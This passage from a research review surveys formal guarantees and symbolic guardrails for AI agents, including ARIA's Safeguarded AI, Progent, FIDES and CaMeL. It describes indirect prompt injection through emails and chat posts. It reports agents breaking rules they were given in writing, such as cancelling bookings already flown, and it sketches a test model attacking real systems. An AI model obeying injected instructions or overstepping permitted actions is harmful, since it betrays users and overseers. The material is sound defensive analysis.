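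This is a much narrower promise than "safe by design". LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and says the paper proposes experiments to test those assumptions. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. It has since received a major grant from the Gates Foundation and a promise of support from the Canadian government, The Logic reported.

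Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he was now "very confident" that people can build AI without hidden goals. Three years earlier, he said, he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. He attributed the change to his work at LawZero, not to any single breakthrough.

According to The Logic, LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to adapt an existing language model for the first version and to train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. If LawZero follows that plan, its first product will be built on a model that learned by imitating people, and the theorem does not cover such models.

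### Costly proofs and missing models

Critics of guaranteed safety argue that proofs about powerful AI systems would take too much work. They also make a separate objection, easily confused with the first, that nobody has a good enough model of the world or definition of harm to base the proofs on.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, objected to both the computing a safety proof would need and the model of the physical world it would rely on. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes him as doubting that anyone could prove a real AGI would stay close to its original goal, except for a fictitious design that needed an infeasible amount of computing. He added that even a successful proof might stop being relevant when physicists next revised their theories.

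Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued that proofs apply to symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it. For the threats that worry people most, such as engineered diseases, Dickson thought both would remain far too crude. He also pointed out that a proof about a physical machine remains useful only if someone keeps inspecting the machine. Fetzer had objected to all program verification on similar grounds, but Dickson's version is harder to answer because he names specific missing models, such as one of the human body.

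Bloomfield and Rushby's finding that the failures in aircraft software came from the requirements supports the same complaint, because aircraft have far clearer requirements than a general-purpose assistant does.

Dalrymple and colleagues had prepared three replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee instead of a false one. This works for uncertainty the modellers know about, like the three rival theories of disease, but not for a mechanism nobody has thought of.

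Second, they argued that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. That is a good answer to the claim that such models are impossible in principle. But an AI that can predict whether a plan will succeed may still be unable to predict its side effects, and the AI's knowledge may be in a form that nobody can inspect.

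Their third reply was that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a strong reason to write models down, but stating the assumptions does not make them more likely to be correct.

Nora Ammann, another co-author, now directs Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded programme based on these ideas. In *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026, Ammann accepts much of the critics' point. As AI takes over the work of proving, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that help people express what they want, search for hidden assumptions and notice when a running system's surroundings no longer match its model. For scientific models of climates or epidemics, Ammann suggests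 that verifiers may have to check consistency instead of correctness. In 1985, Brian Cantwell Smith had recommended the same change of wording for all program proofs.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

The objection that formal proofs take too much work to produce has become much less convincing. In 2023, the best result Tegmark and Omohundro could report was a system that had found proofs for 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a library that people had already proved. On a single day in October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

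Language models were already writing small verified programs in 2025, although verifying a large program is different from proving a theorem. For software with a clear specification, it is no longer reasonable to assume that proofs will continue to take too much work.

None of this resolves the objection about models. Mathematicians have often agreed for decades on what a famous conjecture states, so its specification already exists, and no experiment could show that it describes the wrong numbers. In the DNA example, someone first has to write down a theory of how molecules cause disease. An AI could then prove overnight that, according to that theory, a sequence's risk is below one in a million, and the proof checker would accept the proof even if the theory were false.

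AI can help with models as well. Dalrymple and colleagues expected it to suggest and criticise specifications and to find cases where two versions disagree, and it could also propose theories of disease. A computer can check a proof in seconds, and nobody has to trust the proof's author, but biologists have to test a theory of disease with experiments, which take months and still cannot cover every molecule.

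### The change of direction at ARIA

ARIA, the British agency that funds Safeguarded AI, has acted on both developments. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was its first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries with mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that approves its outputs.

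In November 2025 Dalrymple cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to write the models and proofs. He wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now expected many of the required abilities to arrive "soon by default", so ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to open-source tools for modelling and verification.

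In a second, deeper change, ARIA dropped the next round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the speed of progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Gatekeepers can control an AI only if people cannot get an equally dangerous one without a gatekeeper. Ammann added in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

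The programme originally aimed to build a verified barrier around the AI, but its focus is now mainly on using AI to build verified barriers around systems that other AIs might attack. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall is a sensible choice because it has an exact specification and a controlled interface, but this demonstration does not attempt to guarantee the safety of general-purpose AI.

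Dalrymple has since become the programme's technical adviser. Researchers on one of its earlier projects, on medicine supplies, have interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains, and they are working with companies to test their tools. In 2026 ARIA also invited teams to build verified security software, and others to attack it. Ammann says one of the programme's open questions is whether to assume that leading AI models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", which the original gatekeeper was supposed to make less important.

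### Safety cases

The companies that build the most capable models have mostly taken a different approach. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Fox and Thomson had recommended safety cases for medical software in 2003. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

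A safety case sets out beliefs, such as that a model in training cannot reach the internet, and the reasons for them, without claiming that harm is impossible. A proof about the network software could be one of those reasons, alongside test results, records of past incidents and a plan for what to do if the barrier fails. OpenAI described precautions of this sort in the same document. Its frontier training has no live internet access, its strongest models continually try to break the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Having a way to halt jobs suggests that OpenAI does not assume the block on internet access will always hold.

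Safety cases are better suited than formal proofs to systems that nobody can specify completely, because they can include evidence about sensors, staff and attackers that no theorem covers. But they have no equivalent of a proof checker. A reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and a company that wants to release a product has an interest in a favourable judgement.

The two approaches can be combined. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves called for a "positive safety case" with quantitative guarantees, and wanted regulators and the public to be able to challenge its assumptions. LawZero presents its theorem as a "formal safety case". As part of a safety case, a theorem can rule out one route to disaster, such as a predictor that acquires hidden goals, but other evidence must address incomplete data, misuse and whatever people build on top of the predictor.

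## 2023–2026: Rule-based limits on language-model agents

Most companies that use language models need assurance about specific actions rather than a guarantee about AI in general. For example, an airline wants to be sure that its customer-service program never refunds a flight the customer has already taken. This rule concerns one function and one entry in the airline's records, whereas Guaranteed Safe AI would require a model of everything the program's outputs might cause. Since 2023, researchers have tried to enforce such rules with ordinary code placed between a language model and the systems it can change.

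### How an agent acts, and where to check it

A language model produces only text. Developers turn it into an *agent* by connecting it to a program that can call *tools*, which are functions such as "look up a booking" or "send an email". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with either an answer or a request to call a named tool with specific arguments, such as a booking number. If the model requests a call, the program makes it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

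The model therefore reaches the airline's database only through the surrounding program, which can refuse its requests. The best place for a check is between the model's request and the tool call, because a tool's name and arguments are structured data that ordinary code can compare with a rule. Developers can also filter the model's input or output text, or check a whole plan before any tool runs.

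The agent may also read text written by an attacker. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails about a project, and one email contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an outsider. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. The model may obey because the instruction arrives in the same stream of text as everything else.

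### Learned and symbolic guardrails

A *learned guardrail* is a second model that judges whether a request, an answer or a tool call looks dangerous. A *symbolic guardrail* makes the same decision using explicit rules in ordinary code or logic. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) point out that a learned guardrail can make harm less likely but cannot rule it out, because nobody can reason formally about what the second model will do.

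Product descriptions often don't distinguish clearly between rule-based and learned guardrails. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, describes guardrails for language models as "programmable, rule-based systems", but classes three well-known ones, Llama Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, as mixtures of learned and symbolic parts. Developers can program NeMo Guardrails, but according to Hong and colleagues, it uses models as judges when it runs. A rule such as "if the user asks for medical advice, refuse" is easy to read, but if a model decides whether the user has asked for medical advice, the rule is only as reliable as that decision. Arkin's governor similarly depended on its target labels.

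Hong and colleagues also count a guardrail as probabilistic if a model wrote its rules. That seems too strict when the model writes them in advance, because a person can read and test the code before anyone relies on it.

The main symbolic mechanisms are easiest to tell apart by example:

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Validation of arguments | Cancel a booking only if it belongs to the customer who is asking. |
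| Least privilege | Give the airline's agent tools for bookings, but none for running code. |
| Rules on the order of actions | Block every other tool until the customer has logged in. |
| Privilege policy for a task | During this task, send chat messages only to the user's own account. |
| Tracking of untrusted data | Never send money to an account number that came from an incoming email. |

In Weld and Etzioni's example of a full disk, least privilege would have protected the files if the agent had a tool for moving documents to tape but no tool for deleting them.

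### An airline rule in code

One of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues studied simulates an airline's service desk. The agent may not cancel or refund a booking if the customer has already flown any part of it. This rule appears only in the model's instructions, and agents sometimes cancel such bookings anyway.

To enforce the rule, a programmer first finds the tools that could break it, here the one that cancels bookings. The next step is to find a record that settles the question, such as whether each flight has departed. The programmer then puts the test inside the tool, so that no call can avoid it:

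```
def cancel_booking(booking_id, customer):
    booking = records.find(booking_id)
    if booking.owner != customer:
        return "Refused: this booking belongs to someone else."
    if any(flight.departed for flight in booking.flights):
        return "Refused: the customer has flown part of this booking."
    return records.cancel_and_refund(booking)
```

Suppose a customer flew to Chicago on Monday and is due to fly home on Friday. On Wednesday the customer tells the agent a moving story and asks for a full refund. The code doesn't receive the story, so even if the story leads the model to call the tool, the second test finds Monday's flight and blocks the refund.

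This function is guaranteed never to refund a booking that includes a flight marked as departed. All five gaps can still occur. If the plane left ten minutes ago and nobody has updated the record, the refund goes through (a perception gap). If the record changes between the test and the refund, the code acts on old information (a model gap). If the agent can also issue vouchers, it may give the customer the same money another way (a scope gap). If the airline itself cancels Friday's flight, the customer may well be owed money that the code blocks (a specification gap).

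The `customer` value could create an implementation gap. It should come from the login system, but in the version that Hong and colleagues tested, the model supplied the customer's identity as an extra argument. The ownership test was therefore only as reliable as the model's output.

### AgentSpec and Progent

Programmers can write a few such tests by hand, but agents with many tools need many rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a small language for writing them. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can require that before any bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent asks the user to confirm. A condition can refer to everything the agent has done so far, so rules can also control the order of actions.

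The guarantee a rule provides depends on what it does when triggered. Stopping the agent gives a firm guarantee, while asking the user gives one that depends on the user's attention. A rule can also tell the model to re-examine its own plan, but this guarantees nothing about what the model does next.

Wang and colleagues tested their hand-written rules on an agent that carries out household tasks. The rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories, but the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. One rule lets the agent pour liquid only onto things on a list, so it can water a houseplant but cannot pour water on a laptop. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks, so these results are weak evidence of how well the rules would work against dangers that nobody has described.

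When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87 per cent of risky programs in a separate test on code. Some misses happened because the rules protected only the files named in the examples. ONCOCIN's rule checker could not have found that kind of omission either. Other rules were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring that the model wrote when told to prevent harm from pouring liquids.

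*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) also has a model write rules, but limits how the model can change them later. A policy lists the tools and arguments that the agent may use for one task, and ordinary code blocks everything else. After a tool returns new information, the model may propose a new policy. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. The change takes effect automatically unless it would allow such a call, in which case it needs approval.

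For example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarising recent messages and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Allowing the tools for these tasks widens the policy, so someone has to approve the change. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name, which needs no approval because it narrows the policy. If an instruction planted in one of the messages then leads the model to propose letting the agent email a stranger, the solver detects the wider permission and the approver can refuse.

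Shi and colleagues proved that under Progent, an agent's permissions never grow without approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. But that test automatically approved every policy change that widened permissions, to imitate a careless user, so the improvement came from how well the model wrote the policies, not from the proven guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every change that widened permissions, no attacks succeeded, and only 6 per cent of the changes needed review.

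The theorem also does not show that the first policy is right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which are hard to write. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop an attacker from steering the agent between permitted choices, such as which of two products to buy, or from corrupting what the agent tells the user.

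### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels each piece of data with whether it is trusted and who may read it. Anything derived from untrusted data is also untrusted. Before an important tool call, ordinary code checks the labels and blocks the call if untrusted data could have influenced the decision to make it.

Applied simply, this would stop an agent from doing anything important after it read one email from outside. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text under a name, such as "email 1", and shows the main model only the name. The model can forward the email without reading it. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, read the email and answer a narrow question, such as whether it asks for a meeting. If the only possible answers are yes and no, an attacker can influence only one bit of information.

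On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without checks. With checks, Costa and colleagues found no real successes, after reviewing the benchmark's scoring by hand. The cost was high, as these completion rates with OpenAI's GPT-4o and no attacks show:

| Type of task | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
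| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Better models recover some of this loss. With o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. But many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids, so a better model cannot complete them unless someone relaxes the policy.

The labels in this test were unusually good because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every type of data field that the benchmark's attacks used. In a real office, someone has to decide which senders and files to trust, and a wrong label would let an attack through without breaking any rule. The guarantee also does not cover information that an observer could infer from the order of the agent's actions. An email can still corrupt its own summary, for example by making the second model return a blank one.

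Google DeepMind's CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data more sharply. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL's main model writes a complete program from the user's request before anything reads untrusted data. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in a chat channel and message him, an attacker who has posted in the channel can change the address but cannot add a step to the program. CaMeL also tags each value with its source, so a policy can block messages to an address that came from an untrusted post. That policy would also block an honest request if the address appeared only there.

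CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it cannot naturally express a rule such as "if you open an incident ticket, you must eventually close it or pass it on". Nikolaou and colleagues add a model checker, the kind of tool NASA used on Remote Agent, to examine the whole program before it runs. The model checker caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote for an agent that handles security alerts. A simplified CaMeL caught one, as they expected, because they had chosen rules it could not express.

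Specifications can easily go wrong. One of the seven rules requires every plan to disconnect the suspect computer from the network, so it would reject a plan that correctly dismissed a false alarm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) raises a different problem: CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python and inherit features of that language that make strong guarantees difficult.

### The Carnegie Mellon study

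Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked how many of the rules people want agents to follow could be enforced symbolically. They first reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Of these, 61 per cent gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24 per cent gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". In one benchmark, agents are supposed to refuse to forge a passport but are never told that safety comes before obedience. Only seven benchmarks stated verifiable requirements. In five of those, the requirements applied to more than one task, and all five concerned agents with a specific job.

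The researchers then classified the requirements in three rulebooks. Two came from existing benchmarks, one for the airline's service desk and one for a voice assistant in a car. The third was for an assistant that handles medical records. That assistant's benchmark had no rulebook, so a language model wrote part of one and an automated version of Leveson's hazard analysis produced the rest.

| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by symbolic rules |
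|---|---|---|
| Airline service desk | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| Car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. About two-thirds of the 93 needed only validation of a tool's arguments, as in the airline code above. The rest of the 88 needed fixed formats for tool calls, confirmation screens or standard replies. Only five requirements, all medical, needed control over the order of actions or the flow of data. Agents like these would rarely need FIDES or CaMeL, although neither the airline nor the car rulebook was written mainly to protect against hostile documents.

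The other 33 requirements, or 26 per cent, fell mostly into four groups:

- *Manner*: a medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid giving medical opinions.
- *Invented information*: the airline's agent should say nothing that did not come from the customer or a tool.
- *Procedure*: the agent should ask for the customer's details before asking about the trip.
- *Common sense*: the agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it.

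Most of these requirements depend on what a sentence means, which a tool call doesn't record. Engineers can sometimes replace such a requirement with one that code can check. For instance, they could split the booking procedure between several agents that work in a fixed order. They could also block compensation until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but then a customer who writes "you owe me for the hotel" would get nothing.

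The 74 per cent is a share of the requirements and does not measure how much harm the enforceable rules would prevent. A medical assistant that invents a test result might do more damage than one that breaks several of the enforceable rules. A requirement also only had to be one that someone with the right knowledge could write a check for to count as enforceable. The team left out ten of the enforceable medical rules because they required expertise it lacked, such as knowing the correct dosage units for different drugs.

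### Violations and completed tasks

Finally, Hong and colleagues ran the agents with and without the checks. Every agent had the full rulebook in its instructions.

| Test | Model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
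| Medical | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical, hostile users | GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

With the checks in place, the violation rate was zero by construction, because the same code detected and blocked violations. The informative result is how often the models broke rules they had been given in writing. Newer models probably break them less often, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4o, but an airline that needs a rule never to be broken would still have to enforce it in code.

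Narrower tools also reduced rule-breaking. The medical agent broke a rule in 39 per cent of ordinary runs when it could send any request to the records system, and in 23 per cent when it had eight specific tools instead.

The checks did not reduce the number of completed tasks. The gains were statistically significant in the car and medical tests but not in the airline test, which had only 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal helps because it identifies the rule the call broke, so the agent can try something else. FIDES reduced task completion much more because it blocks whole classes of action once untrusted data is involved, whereas these checks block only particular wrong calls.

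### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a formal check on a model's responses. Its preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. The general-release announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), instead claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS repeated the 99% figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

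A proof is either valid or not, so a percentage indicates that part of the process is not a proof. The wording is also ambiguous. It could mean that the check approves 99 per cent of correct answers, without measuring how many wrong ones it approves. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the check approves 891 of those and 50 of the 100 wrong ones. It would meet the advertised figure in this sense, but about 1 in 19 of the answers it approved would be wrong.

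No proof covers the translation from ordinary language into logic. *VERAFI* (2025) explains that Amazon's checks use language models to turn a written policy into formal rules. Each response must then be expressed in the same logical terms before a solver can check it. Suppose an airline gives refunds within 24 hours of booking. At noon on Tuesday, a customer says that they booked "yesterday morning", and the agent approves a refund. If the translation records "yesterday morning" as "24 hours ago", the solver can correctly prove that the refund follows the policy, even though the customer booked at 9 a.m. on Monday, 27 hours earlier.

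*Position* (2026), a paper on combining neural networks with symbolic checkers, defends this arrangement, arguing that translating a claim and passing it to a sound checker keeps the final check sound, whereas relying on a learned judge does not. This is an advantage, but the checker certifies only the translated claim, which may not match the original. AWS has recognised this problem and in June 2026 added tools to reduce "ambiguous translation results", described in its *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

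AWS's documentation page *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that the checks only report what they find, and that the customer's own software must decide whether to show, rewrite or query the response.

### Tests that reached real systems

A symbolic guardrail can check only the actions that pass through it. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) describe a checker for agents that manage cloud computers. It compares each proposed change with a set of policies and the true state of the system. They show that an agent can make only changes the policies allow, on the explicit assumption that every change goes through the checker. The result does not cover changes made through another connection that an administrator has left open.

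A misconfigured test could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into computers by giving it a simulated network to attack and telling it that nothing there is real. If someone has left the test machine connected to the internet, the model may attack a real company's systems while doing what it was asked.

This would be an implementation gap, because the design relies on isolation to make the test safe and the running configuration does not provide it. Rules about individual actions would be of limited use, since the purpose of the test is to find out whether the model can break into systems. Without isolation, the only protection left is the model's own judgement, and the model has been told that the targets are simulated.

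Software that looks for another way to finish its task is more likely than a driverless train to find a connection its engineers forgot. Engineers can at least test a complete block on internet access before each run by trying to connect themselves.
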